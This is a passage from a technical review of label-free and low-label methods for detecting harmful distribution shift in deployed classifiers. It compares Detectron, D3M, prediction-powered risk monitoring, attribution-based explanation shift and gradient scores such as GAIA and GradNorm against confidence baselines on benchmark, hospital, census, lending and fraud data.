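| Classifier two-sample test on inputs | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% | 15%, 98% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% | 24%, 82% |
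| Detectron, entropy | 35%, **92%** | 97%, **100%** | 45%, **100%** |

On the tissue slides, Detectron's advantage over confidence and ordinary ensembles was largest in small samples. On the new photos, its advantage grew with sample size. The entropy version beat the better ensemble test by 2 percentage points with 10 inputs and by 18 with 50. On the heart data, the classifier two-sample test caught up with Detectron at about 40 patients, and the softmax and ensemble tests did at about 100. Part of the gap on these data may come from the model type, because Detectron and the classifier two-sample test used boosted trees while the other methods used a neural network. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) adopts Detectron because it works well with fewer than 100 samples and needs little tuning.

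Detectron's disagreements give some information about the deployed model's errors. On the new photos, the model was more accurate on inputs where every copy agreed with it, and this accuracy rose with the number of copies.

#### Possible harm and actual harm

The 5 percent false-positive rate covers only samples from the reference distribution. Because all three benchmark shifts were harmful, the results do not show how often Detectron raises an alarm when inputs change harmlessly. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photos of light-skinned celebrities, and Detectron quickly raised an alarm when the model received photos of people with darker skin. They warn that such alarms could lead operators to withhold a model from whole groups of people.

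The twin formulas $x_1+x_2$ and $\min(x_1,1)+x_2$ show why an alarm need not mean harm. They are equally accurate on the reference data but differ on the new data. If the model class included the second formula, a disagreement test for numerical predictions would find it and raise an alarm, whichever formula was correct.

Disagreement also depends on which classifiers the search includes. A very flexible class will contain one that disagrees with the deployed model on almost any new input, and a very restricted class may contain none even when the deployed model is wrong. Copies trained for too long also learn to disagree on every sample, shifted or not.

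### A correction to Detectron's loss

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in how Detectron trains its copies when there are more than two classes. Let y be the deployed model's class for a new input, and let $p_c$ be the probability that the copy gives to class c. With K classes, the original loss and the proposed replacement are

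$$\ell_{\text{old}}=-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq y}\log p_c, \qquad \ell_{\text{new}}=-\log(1-p_y).$$

The old loss is lowest when the copy spreads its probability evenly over all the other classes, but disagreement only requires the copy to rank one other class above y.

Suppose a kind of input occurs in both datasets, so that training rewards both agreement and disagreement on it. If there are three classes, and agreement has a weight of 0.9 and disagreement a weight of 1, the copy should disagree. But with the old loss, the best output gives y a probability of 0.47 and each other class 0.26, so the copy still predicts y.

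The new loss also sets the probability of y to 0.47, but it does not determine how the remaining 0.53 is split. The copy can reach the minimum with (0.47, 0.53, 0), which disagrees, or with (0.47, 0.26, 0.26), which still agrees. This contradicts the claim by Marchant and colleagues that minimizing the new loss always leads to the greatest possible disagreement. The new loss allows disagreement where the old one rules it out, but does not guarantee it.

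The correction did improve detection in practice. Marchant and colleagues ran Detectron on the heart data with five levels of disease severity and measured how well it separated shifted samples from unshifted ones. The correction raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients, from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20, and from 0.995 to 1.000 with 50. The losses are equivalent with two classes, so the correction does not affect the heart and tissue results in the table above.

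### Disagreement monitoring without retraining

Detectron needs the original training data and several rounds of training for every new sample. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a cheaper method called D3M:

1. Train a network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over logits for each input instead of a single set.
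2. Take a batch of held-out reference inputs and draw 5,000 sets of random predictions for it. For each set, calculate how often it differs from the network's average prediction, and record the highest rate.
3. Repeat step 2 for 1,000 batches.
4. Do the same with a new batch, and raise an alarm if its highest disagreement rate is above a chosen percentile of the reference rates.

D3M works partly like a confidence score. It varies only the model's last layer, which produces predictions that mostly agree, so Nguyen, Shui and colleagues add variety by drawing each class label at random from the softmax probabilities. If the top class has a probability of 0.9, about 10 percent of the draws give another label, even when the logits do not vary. D3M can therefore miss confident errors, as MSP does.

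#### Detection rates

| New inputs per batch | New photos | Tissue slides | Heart patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 38% |
| 50 | 74% | 99% | 69% |
| 200 | 99% | 100% | 99% |

These rates come from the same three benchmarks, but they are not directly comparable with Detectron's. D3M ran at a 10 percent significance level, while the paper's baseline figures match those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5 percent. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly by how well D3M detected the harmful shifts, which an operator could not do before such a shift occurred. They left out runs with a false-positive rate of 10 percent or more on unshifted data. Even so, results on the heart data varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50.

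#### A test on harmless shift

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues also tested a shift that barely reduced performance. They trained a model on hospital records up to 2017 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then ran it on records from later half-years. At the 5 percent level, D3M's false-alarm rate stayed low and below the baselines' rates, though the paper plots these rates without listing them.

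To test a harmful shift, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data. Performance dropped clearly as the share of older patients grew, and all the methods detected the change. This is better evidence than the benchmarks because it includes both harmful and harmless shifts, but it covers only one harmless shift, in one hospital dataset.

#### What the guarantee covers

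D3M's guarantees apply to an idealized version that searches for rival classifiers directly. For these guarantees, a shift is defined as deteriorating if some rival classifier does about as well as the deployed model on reference data but disagrees with it more often on new data. If the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, and the model class includes the correct classifier, every shift that raises the deployed model's error meets this definition, because the correct classifier is itself such a rival.

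Nguyen, Shui and colleagues derive a result that an alarm implies harm under two conditions, but no shift can meet both. The first is that the input distributions differ by at most κ in total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. The second is that the rate of disagreement between two classifiers rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is an upper bound on the classifiers' reference error. Disagreement is itself an event, so under the first condition its rate can rise by at most κ.

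The guarantee against false alarms therefore applies only when no rival classifier disagrees more on the new data. It does not cover the harmless swap if the model class includes the twin's formula. According to the paper, most shifts count as deteriorating when the model class is very flexible.

Harmful shifts can also go undetected. If the deployed model is poorly trained, rival classifiers may already disagree with it so much on reference data that their disagreement on the new data cannot be noticeably higher. The idealized test then detects harmful shifts about as rarely as it raises false alarms.

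### Estimating errors over time

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, by Amoukou and colleagues, extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to unlabeled data by replacing the true errors with estimates. According to Zhang and colleagues, its guarantee requires a calibration assumption that is hard to check, and such methods typically need many samples.

An error estimate built from reference data can also miss new kinds of error. In the harmful twin, the model's formula is exactly right on the reference data, so an estimator could not learn from that data that large values of $x_1$ cause errors.

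Zhang and colleagues describe another label-free monitor, which Schirmer and colleagues introduced in 2025. It flags inputs using a stand-in for the loss, such as low confidence, and corrects for flagged inputs that the model gets right. Suppose that 6 percent of reference inputs are flagged but correctly classified, and that the monitor flags 20 percent of new inputs. The monitor's lower bound on the share of new predictions that are wrong is then 20 − 6 = 14 percent.

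This conclusion assumes that, in the new data, the share of inputs that the monitor flags but the model gets right is at most 6 percent plus the share of errors that the monitor misses. A harmless rise in ambiguous inputs can break this assumption. If the monitor flags 20 percent of inputs, but 18 of those 20 percentage points are inputs the model gets right, and the model makes no other errors, the true error rate is only 2 percent.

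### Adding a few true labels

Zhang and colleagues avoid assumptions about calibration by using a small number of true labels. Their method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, works as follows at each time step:

1. Collect a few labeled inputs and a larger number of unlabeled ones. The experiments used 1 and 15.
2. Use a second model, or the deployed model itself, to generate synthetic labels for all of them.
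3. Estimate the deployed model's error on the unlabeled inputs from the synthetic labels.
4. On the labeled inputs, measure how far the synthetic labels misjudge the error, and correct the estimate by that amount.
5. Raise an alarm when a lower bound on the running risk exceeds an upper bound on the reference risk plus the tolerance.

Suppose the synthetic labels give an error rate of 10 percent on the unlabeled inputs. On the labeled inputs, the synthetic labels give 11 percent and the true labels give 15 percent. The corrected estimate is 10 + (15 − 11) = 14 percent. This estimate is correct on average, however bad the synthetic labels are, because their mistakes affect both groups equally. Better synthetic labels reduce its random variation, which allows an earlier alarm.

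The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, even if the inputs change greatly without causing harm. None of the detectors that use only unlabeled data can guarantee this without further assumptions. Most of the experiments set the limit at 25 percent, which is high for a system that runs for years. In a separate test with a language model, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15 percent target throughout.

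#### How much time the extra data save

Zhang and colleagues compared three monitors on an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the images. They also tested a language model that began receiving harder questions at step 200.

| | Image classifier | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running risk exceeds the tolerance | Step 600 | Step 280 |
| Prediction-powered monitor raises an alarm | About step 760 | About step 500 |
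| Monitor with labels only raises an alarm | About step 800 | About step 530 |
| Monitor without labels raises an alarm | Not during the test | Not reported |

Synthetic labels shortened the delay on the images from about 200 steps to 160, but the alarm still came well after the harm began. By then the monitor had used 760 true labels and 11,400 unlabeled inputs. On the language task, synthetic labels helped more when they came from a better model. The average alarm came at step 509 with a small open model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

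The guarantee requires the labeled and unlabeled inputs at each step to come from the same distribution. A hospital could meet this condition by having a radiologist label a random sample of today's scans. A lender cannot label a sample of this month's applicants because their loans have no outcomes yet.

### The missing comparison with explanation shift

Ginsberg et al., Marchant et al., Nguyen et al. and Zhang et al. do not compare their harm detectors with an explanation shift detector. Nguyen et al. cite a 2023 method by Wang, Huang and Yao that uses feature attributions to detect harmful shift, but they do not test it.

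An explanation shift detector applies the classifier two-sample test to attributions, so the test's results on inputs give a rough idea of how many inputs the detector might need. On the heart data, which have nine features, the test on inputs detected 15 percent of shifts with 10 patients, 51 percent with 20 and 98 percent with 50. Testing attributions might detect more shifts if the model ignores features that mostly add noise. But the detector would also have to split the new sample into training and test halves, leaving only five patients in each half of a sample of ten.

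A useful comparison would run all the detectors on the same fixed model and the same samples. It would include large harmless shifts as well as harmful ones, because a detector that flags every change in the inputs would get a perfect score if all the shifts were harmful.

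## Evidence from tabular data: sensitivity to shift and sensitivity to harm

Premise 3 is that attribution alarms separate harmful shifts from harmless ones better than confidence alarms do. To test this, researchers need labels for the new data so they can compare each detector's readings with the model's actual error. The main experiments on explanation shift measure how well a detector tracks the size of a shift, but they don't compare its readings with the model's error.

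### Following the size of a shift

Mougan and colleagues gradually increased the shift in two tests. The first was the earlier synthetic test, in which a boosted tree model predicts $x_1x_2+x_3$ and the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ rises. In the second, they trained income models on census data from White people, without race as a feature, then increased the share of new data that came from a group absent from the training data.

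The table shows the correlation between each detector's reading and the size of the shift.

| Detector | Synthetic data, boosted trees | Unseen group, logistic regression | Unseen group, boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation shift | **0.99** | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier two-sample test on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
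| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | **0.99** | **0.99** |
| Classifier two-sample test on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Order of features (NDCG) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Bootstrap uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Explanation shift did well in all three columns, but so did the Wasserstein distance between predictions, which needs no attributions. On the unseen group, the simplest test on the inputs did slightly better than both. The paper's discussion says that explanation shift beat the best baselines on this group, but also that its difference from the input test was statistically insignificant.

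The two input-based tests were weak baselines on the synthetic data. One checks each feature separately, and the other probably used a linear classifier, so neither could detect a change in correlation.

Bootstrap uncertainty is the only confidence-based baseline. It trains the model many times on random resamples of the training data and measures how much the predictions vary, similar to ensemble disagreement. Mougan and colleagues did not test maximum softmax probability (MSP), energy scores or deep ensembles.

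The low score for uncertainty on the synthetic data may not be a failure. The training data already covered most of the region where the new inputs fell, and the relation between inputs and correct answers stayed the same, so the model's error may have risen very little. Mougan and colleagues did not report the error at each step, but if it rose very little, a detector that followed the correlation closely would have raised a false alarm.

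Correlation also does not measure how strongly a detector responds. If a detector's AUROC rose in equal steps from 0.500 to 0.505, the correlation would be 1, but no operator could distinguish those values from chance in a modest batch.

### Census data from other states

Mougan and colleagues also trained a boosted tree model on 2014 California data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They compared its attributions on held-out California data with those on 2018 data from California, five other states and Puerto Rico. The detector's AUROC was closest to its no-shift level for California in 2018 and highest for Puerto Rico.

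The survey records everyone's income, so it was possible to check whether the model was least accurate where the detector's AUROC was highest, but the paper reports only the detector's results.

Much of the shift came from place of birth. The distance between the detector's weights for this feature was 0.81 in Puerto Rico and 1.1 in Kansas, but only 0.014 in California in 2018. Few people in Kansas were born in California, so this feature will shift whenever a lender or agency moves a model between the two states. Whether accuracy falls depends on what the model learned about birthplaces, and the attributions cannot show whether what it learned was correct.

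The ranking of places depended on the task. For a model that predicted whether a commute took more than 20 minutes, Kansas had the highest AUROC. For a model that predicted whether adults aged 18 to 35 had lived at the same address a year earlier, every place except Puerto Rico had an AUROC below 0.70. This suggests that the detector responds to how a model uses its inputs, though some of the features also differed between tasks.

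### Simple models look stable

The detector detected almost no shift when the monitored model was a decision tree with one or two levels. Its AUROC rose as Mougan and colleagues made the model more complex. This happened both with an unseen group in census data and with a model of developers' pay, which they trained on survey answers from the United States and ran on answers from France.

A one-level decision tree uses only one feature, so its attributions cannot reflect changes in any other. Stable attributions from a simple model may therefore mean only that the model does not use the features that changed.

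The same problem makes it hard to compare models. On one shift in census income data, a logistic regression detector had an AUROC of 0.551 for a decision tree and 0.605 for XGBoost. The higher AUROC does not mean that XGBoost's accuracy fell more.

### A comparison with actual error

Mougan Navarro, the lead researcher on explanation shift, ran a more relevant test in a doctoral thesis. It compares explanation shift and bootstrap uncertainty with a model's real squared error on eight public datasets, which range from 517 to 45,730 rows:

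1. Sort a dataset by one numerical feature, such as temperature, and split it into thirds.
2. Train the model on the middle third, so that the outer thirds contain values it has never seen.
3. Slide a window of 50 rows along the sorted data. In each window, record the detector's reading and the model's mean squared error.
4. Put both series on the same scale by standardizing them, and average the absolute difference between them over the outer thirds.

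A lower score means that the detector follows the error more closely. The table shows averages over the eight datasets.

| Model | Explanation shift | Bootstrap uncertainty | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | Test on predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 0.85 | **0.71** | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Poisson regression | 0.94 | **0.79** | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Decision tree | 0.77 | **0.49** | 0.52 | 0.80 |
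| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.74 | **0.50** | 0.73 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 | **0.58** | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | **0.68** | 0.72 | 0.74 |

For all six models, uncertainty followed the error more closely than explanation shift did. Even the simple test on inputs followed the error more closely than explanation shift for five of the models, and did equally well for the sixth.

If both series were normally distributed and had a correlation of r, their average difference would be

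$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\sqrt{1-r}\approx 1.13\sqrt{1-r}.$$

By this guide, the scores for gradient boosting correspond to correlations with the error of about 0.4 for explanation shift and 0.74 for uncertainty. The conversion is approximate because squared errors are rarely normal and the scores leave out the middle third.

The gap was wider on synthetic data. Mougan Navarro trained a linear model on a target that depended linearly on one feature, quadratically on a second and not at all on a third, then moved each feature far outside its training range. Uncertainty scored 0.18 on average, while explanation shift scored 1.13, about the score expected for two unrelated series.

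This is direct evidence against premise 3, and it comes from a researcher who helped develop both methods. But the test covers only one kind of shift, in which a single feature gradually leaves the range of the training data. Models trained on different resamples tend to disagree more in such regions, which favors the uncertainty method. Windows of 50 rows may also be too small for the explanation shift detector, which trains its own classifier. Results varied considerably between datasets, with standard deviations of 0.23 for uncertainty and 0.18 for explanation shift under gradient boosting.

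All eight datasets are regression tasks, so MSP and energy scores do not apply. The thesis also measures how closely each reading follows the error, not how many false alarms a detector raises at a given threshold.

### Stable rankings and rising errors

*FMMO* tested a coarser use of attributions, ranking features by their mean absolute TreeSHAP value and checking whether the top features change. The study ran random forest and XGBoost models on data about consumer spending, criminal justice, credit and crime rates, and on a synthetic task. It shifted the inputs by adding random noise or by rescaling each feature and changing its mean.

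The paper also reports what confidence-based performance estimation did in five of these cases:

| Data and shift | Model | AUROC before and after | Top three features still in the same position | Confidence-based estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer spending, noise | Random forest | 0.870, 0.870 | 3 of 3 | No alarm |
| Consumer spending, rescaling | Random forest | 0.870, 0.866 | 1 of 3 | No alarm |
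| Crime rates, rescaling | Random forest | 0.902, 0.811 | 0 of 3 | Alarm |
| Synthetic, noise | Random forest | 0.947, 0.846 | 3 of 3 | Showed degradation |
| Synthetic, noise | XGBoost | 0.960, 0.840 | 3 of 3 | Showed degradation |

The confidence-based estimate gave the right answer in all five cases, and the ranking of the top three features did so in two. The ranking stayed the same when noise did not damage the spending model, and it changed completely when rescaling damaged the crime model. With the synthetic random forest, even the top five features kept their order although AUROC fell by ten points.

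On the synthetic data, the less harmful shift changed the feature ranking more. Noise lowered the random forest's AUROC by 10.2 points and left nine of the top ten features in place, while rescaling lowered it by 3.9 points and left four in place.

#### A simple alarm rule

The paper's full results cover 22 combinations of data, model and shift. Suppose an operator raises an alarm whenever the top five features or their order change. How well this works depends on the tolerance for harm:

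| Tolerated fall in AUROC | Harmful cases with an alarm | Harmless cases with an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 9 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| 5 points | 3 of 5 | 10 of 17 |

The rule is useful with a tolerance of two points but does no better than chance with a tolerance of five. The numbers are small and come from related experiments, but they show that the same set of attributions can look like good or bad evidence of harm depending on the tolerance the operator chooses.

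*FMMO* included one real shift, training models on spending data from 2017 to 2019 and testing them on data from 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The random forest's AUROC fell by 1.4 points, and its top five features kept their order. XGBoost's AUROC fell by 2.7 points, and only two of its top five features kept their rank. This is consistent with the idea that attributions change more when a model's performance drops more, but it is only one comparison.

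#### Why the rankings missed some failures

*FMMO* attributes the stable rankings to the way local attribution methods alter the data around one input and fit a simple model to the results. This describes LIME but not TreeSHAP, which calculates Shapley values directly from the trees.

A better explanation is that rankings, like NDCG, are a coarse summary. Noise can make every attribution a less accurate guide to the correct answer without changing which feature has the largest average attribution. The explanation shift detector might have caught changes that the ranking missed, but *FMMO* did not test this.

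#### False positives in one group

The paper's most serious case involves COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend. Adding a strong shift to age and race raised the random forest's false-positive rate from 37.8 to 70.4 percent in the protected group and from 10.2 to 36.2 percent in the privileged group. Age was not among the top five features before or after the shift, so a monitor that checked only those features could not show the change.

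The paper plots a confidence-based estimate of overall AUROC for COMPAS but does not report whether it triggered an alarm. Even a perfect estimate of overall AUROC would not have shown what happened to false positives in one group.

A simple count of each group's positive predictions would probably have caught it without labels. The protected group's accuracy fell by only 4.2 points while its false-positive rate rose by 32.6, so the model must also have correctly identified many more people who reoffended. If half of the group reoffended, the share predicted to reoffend rose by about 28 points. By the efficiency property, a change in the predicted probabilities also changes the full attributions, so an explanation shift detector could have caught it too.

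#### An alarm in every case

*FMMO* recommends a combined monitor that tracks rankings, a simplified copy of the model, a test on the inputs and the confidence-based estimate, and raises an alarm if any of them changes enough. This monitor raised an alarm in all 22 cases, including one in which a random forest for credit decisions had an AUROC of 0.757 both before and after the shift.

The simplified copy was part of the problem. After noise was added to the spending data, only 25 percent of the copy's top features overlapped with those from before, although the monitored model's AUROC stayed the same. The paper acknowledges that tests on harmless cases are needed to measure the risk of false alarms.

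### Emergency departments during COVID-19

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, studied a real shift at a hospital in Southampton, England. They trained an XGBoost model on 40,309 emergency visits to predict which patients the hospital would admit. Its AUROC fell from 0.856 on later pre-pandemic visits to 0.826 on visits during the first weeks of the national lockdown.

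Each week, they calculated each feature's share of the total attribution. Breathing rate and mode of arrival became more important as the pandemic began, while the recorded complaint became less important. These changes made sense because fewer people walked in with minor injuries, staff recorded vital signs more often, and the hospital's system at first had no category for COVID-19, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult".

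The importance of breathing rate had also peaked from December 2019, perhaps because of flu, while the model's performance was still stable. A threshold low enough to react to that peak would have triggered a false alarm about accuracy, although the alarm might have helped staff plan for flu patients. Duckworth and colleagues did not choose a threshold, so their data do not give a false-alarm rate.

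The researchers also did not test a confidence score. The share of patients the hospital admitted rose sharply, and the model's total attributions rose with it, which suggests that its predictions shifted too. The researchers deliberately removed this effect by dividing each patient's attributions by their total. This makes features easier to compare but hides a change that an ordinary test on the predictions might have detected.

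Whether the model's performance improved or worsened depended on the measure. AUROC fell, but average precision rose because a larger share of patients needed admission. At a threshold that caught 75 percent of admissions, the harm was an increase in false alarms among patients who went home.

#### Better ranking, worse bed forecasts

A longer study from Western Australia found even more disagreement between measures. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained an admissions model on 133,814 emergency visits from 2016 and 2017, then tested it without retraining on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

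They measured input shift with the population stability index (PSI). It divides a feature into bins and compares each bin's share of the reference data, p, with its share of the new data, q:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_{\text{bins}}(q-p)\ln\frac{q}{p}.$$

In every quarter but one, the index for the patient's main complaint exceeded 0.25, the researchers' threshold for a high degree of change. Average AUROC still rose from 0.860 to 0.875.

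The predicted probabilities became less reliable, with their average calibration error rising from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. The researchers also added up the probabilities to forecast how many beds the hospital would need each day. The average error of these forecasts rose from almost zero to 7.4 beds, or roughly 12 percent of the hospital's approximately 62 daily admissions.

Confidence-based performance estimation uses the same kind of sum, so it can make similarly large errors when calibration fails. An operator who used the model only to rank patients by urgency would have had no reason to act, but one who used it to plan beds would have needed to retrain it. Retraining cut the average error to about four beds.

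Williams and colleagues did not test attribution monitoring. The main complaint was one of the model's most important features, so its attributions probably shifted too. If they did, an alarm based on them would have been false for someone who cared about ranking but correct for someone who cared about bed forecasts.

### Loans and card fraud

A lending model can also appear to deteriorate because fewer people default. *CredWise* (2026) trained an XGBoost model on loans from 2007 to 2016 and compared its results for 2017 and 2018. Feature importance hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.996 between the two years' rankings and the same top five features. The PSI for the share of available credit that borrowers used rose from 0.10 to 0.33.

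| Measure | 2017 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.709 | 0.711 |
| Accuracy | 64.0% | 65.4% |
| Share of predicted defaulters who defaulted (precision) | 35.4% | 26.0% |
| Share of defaulters whom the model caught (recall) | 67.2% | 64.8% |

The model was about as good at telling defaulters from good borrowers in 2018 as in 2017, although precision fell by more than nine points. The default rate fell from about 23 percent, as implied by the 2017 figures, to 15.8 percent in 2018. If the model had caught the same share of defaulters and wrongly flagged the same share of good borrowers in both years, the lower default rate alone would have cut precision to about 25 percent. The drop in precision while the attribution ranking stayed stable is therefore weak evidence that attributions missed a harmful shift.

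The lower precision could still matter to a lender, because more of the people it rejected would have repaid. The model's confidence would not have been a reliable guide either, since its predicted default probabilities in 2018 differed from actual default rates by an average of 5.9 percentage points, even after calibration. *CredWise* does not run an alarm based on either signal.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested label-free monitoring on about 590,000 online card transactions. The proposed framework includes model uncertainty and disagreement between models, but not attributions. The implemented parts detected every artificial shift in the inputs but missed pure concept shift. Like the first experiments on explanation shift, this shows that the monitor is sensitive to changes in the inputs, but doesn't show that its alarms indicate harm.

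Fraud is also so rare that an average over all transactions can hide changes in the fraudulent ones. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, trained a model on three months of synthetic card data and tracked its feature attributions over the next 21 months. The Jensen–Shannon distance between feature importances in one month and the next (0 when nothing changes) averaged 0.012 for all transactions and 0.057 for fraud.

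Part of this gap is probably due to sample size. Wu used up to 2,000 transactions a month for the overall figure, but each month had only 258 to 592 frauds. When the limit was lowered to 1,000 transactions, the overall distance rose to 0.017. If it kept growing at that rate as samples shrank, it would reach about 0.027 with 400 transactions, so fraud attributions may have moved about twice as much as the rest, not five times.

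A bank must know which transactions were fraudulent before it can monitor attributions for fraud alone. It can immediately monitor the 1 percent of transactions with the highest fraud scores, where the average distance was 0.043. Wu did not compare these changes with the model's monthly error, so they might reflect new types of fraud that the model still caught.

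## Single inputs: attribution scores against confidence in images and text

Premise 4 is that attributions add to what an operator already learns from inputs and confidence. The most direct tests of this use single inputs. They measure whether attributions separate familiar from unfamiliar images, or right from wrong answers, better than maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the energy score do.

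### GAIA's two scores

Attribution heat maps show which parts of an image a classifier relied on. *GAIA* (2023) reports that these maps highlight the object in a familiar image but look messy for an unfamiliar one, and it bases two scores, GAIA-Z and GAIA-A, on this difference.

Both scores use gradients inside the network. The inner layers of an image network produce feature maps, also called channels. Each is a grid of numbers showing where a pattern, such as an edge, appears in the image. The gradient of a logit with respect to one of these numbers measures how fast the logit changes as that number increases.

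GAIA-Z counts the gradients that are not zero:

1. Run the network and take the logit of the predicted class.
2. Compute its gradient with respect to every number in the chosen feature maps.
3. For each channel, find the share of gradients that are not zero.
4. Square these shares, add them up over all channels and layers, and take the square root. A higher score means less familiar.

If 25 percent of the gradients are nonzero in one channel and 50 percent in another, the score is $\sqrt{0.25^2+0.5^2}=0.56$. With 75 and 90 percent, the score is 1.17.

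The paper's theory explains only part of why this works. It proves that a feature whose gradient is always zero gets an attribution of zero, but the finding that unfamiliar images have fewer zeros is experimental. In a ReLU network, a gradient of exactly zero usually means that every path from the feature to the logit passes through an inactive neuron. GAIA-Z therefore mostly measures how much of the network is active, and it ignores the size and sign of the attributions.

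GAIA-A uses the average gradient in each channel and has two parts. The inner part measures how strongly the channel affects the network's last feature map. The output part measures how strongly the last feature map affects the summed log-probabilities of all classes. The score for a channel is

$$\frac{|\text{average inner gradient}|}{\sqrt{|\text{average output gradient}|}},$$

and GAIA-A combines the channels in the same way as GAIA-Z. With an inner gradient of 0.02, the channel's score is 0.1 if the output gradient is 0.04 and 0.2 if it is 0.01.

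Neither score is a Shapley value, since neither uses a background set or adds up to the prediction. Both also score one input at a time, so they do not detect explanation shift as defined earlier, but they still test whether attribution gradients contain information that confidence lacks.

### GAIA's results

The table shows FPR95, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images for the CIFAR networks and four for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

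| Familiar data and network | MSP | Energy | GAIA-A | GAIA-Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.506 | 0.398 | 0.127 | **0.033** |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40 | 0.463 | 0.401 | 0.188 | **0.180** |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.690 | **0.291** |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40 | 0.813 | 0.816 | **0.363** | 0.386 |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 0.770 | 0.710 | **0.374** | 0.529 |

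These gains are large on average, but GAIA-Z did poorly on some datasets. With WideResNet-40 on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 0.152 on photos of house numbers but 0.871 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photos of everyday things, compared with 0.768 for energy. On ImageNet, it detected most images of textures (FPR95 of 0.113) but was slightly worse than MSP on photos of plants and animals (0.651 against 0.637).

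The paper describes both scores as having no settings to tune, but the user still has to choose the layers. The ImageNet figures use only the last of the network's four blocks, which performed best in the paper's comparison on the test images. With all four blocks, FPR95 rises to 0.424 for GAIA-A and 0.633 for GAIA-Z, both still better than the energy score.

### Tests by other researchers

GAIA did much worse in an independent test. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on two CIFAR-100 networks with similar accuracy, one pretrained on a large general image collection and the other trained only on CIFAR-100.

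On the pretrained network, GAIA-A had an average FPR95 of 0.698 and GAIA-Z 0.787, compared with 0.690 for MSP and 0.584 for energy. GAIA-Z's AUROC was below 0.5 on three of the six unfamiliar datasets, where it tended to rank unfamiliar images as more familiar than in-distribution ones. On the network trained from scratch, GAIA-A did better than confidence on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.925 compared with 0.838 for energy and 0.834 for MSP.

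Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities that GAIA detects. They found that energy also did relatively better on networks trained from scratch. Since the two networks were about equally accurate, an operator could not have told from accuracy alone which one suited GAIA.

GAIA also does poorly on vision transformers. According to the paper, this is because the way these networks encode the position of each part of an image makes attribution harder. A more basic problem for GAIA-Z is probably that transformers usually replace ReLU with a smooth function, so their gradients are almost never exactly zero.

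*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) randomly changes the network's parameters, records how far the output for each image moves, and compares the result with those for 1,000 trusted images. On images very unlike the training data, one version did better than a nearest-neighbor method that uses distances between feature vectors instead of attributions (AUROC 0.939 against 0.930 for CIFAR-10 and 0.862 against 0.824 for CIFAR-100). It did worse on images that resembled the training data (0.852 against 0.906 for CIFAR-10 and 0.769 against 0.802 for CIFAR-100).

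### GradNorm and the case against gradients

GradNorm, an older gradient score, appears to use new information but doesn't. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) introduced it in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. It uses gradients with respect to the network's weights instead of its features. It measures the divergence between the softmax output and an even split across all classes, computes the gradient of this divergence for every weight in the last layer, and adds up the absolute values. Familiar images should score higher because their softmax output is usually less even.

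On ImageNet, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 0.547 and an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.710 and 0.827 for the energy score. Gradients from the last layer alone worked better than gradients from the whole network, which gave an AUROC of 0.811.

The last layer is simple enough to work out by hand. Let $h_j$ be the features that enter it, $p_k$ the class probabilities and K the number of classes. The gradient of the divergence with respect to logit k is $p_k-1/K$. The weight that connects feature j to class k multiplies $h_j$, so its gradient is $h_j(p_k-1/K)$. Adding up the absolute values gives

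$$\text{GradNorm}=\Bigl(\sum_j |h_j|\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_k \bigl|p_k-\tfrac1K\bigr|\Bigr).$$

GradNorm is therefore the L1 norm of the last hidden layer's features times a function of the softmax output, so it can be computed without gradients. With features (1, 2) and probabilities (0.88, 0.12), it is 3 × 0.76 = 2.28. With two classes, the softmax factor equals 2 × MSP − 1, so that factor alone ranks inputs exactly as MSP does.

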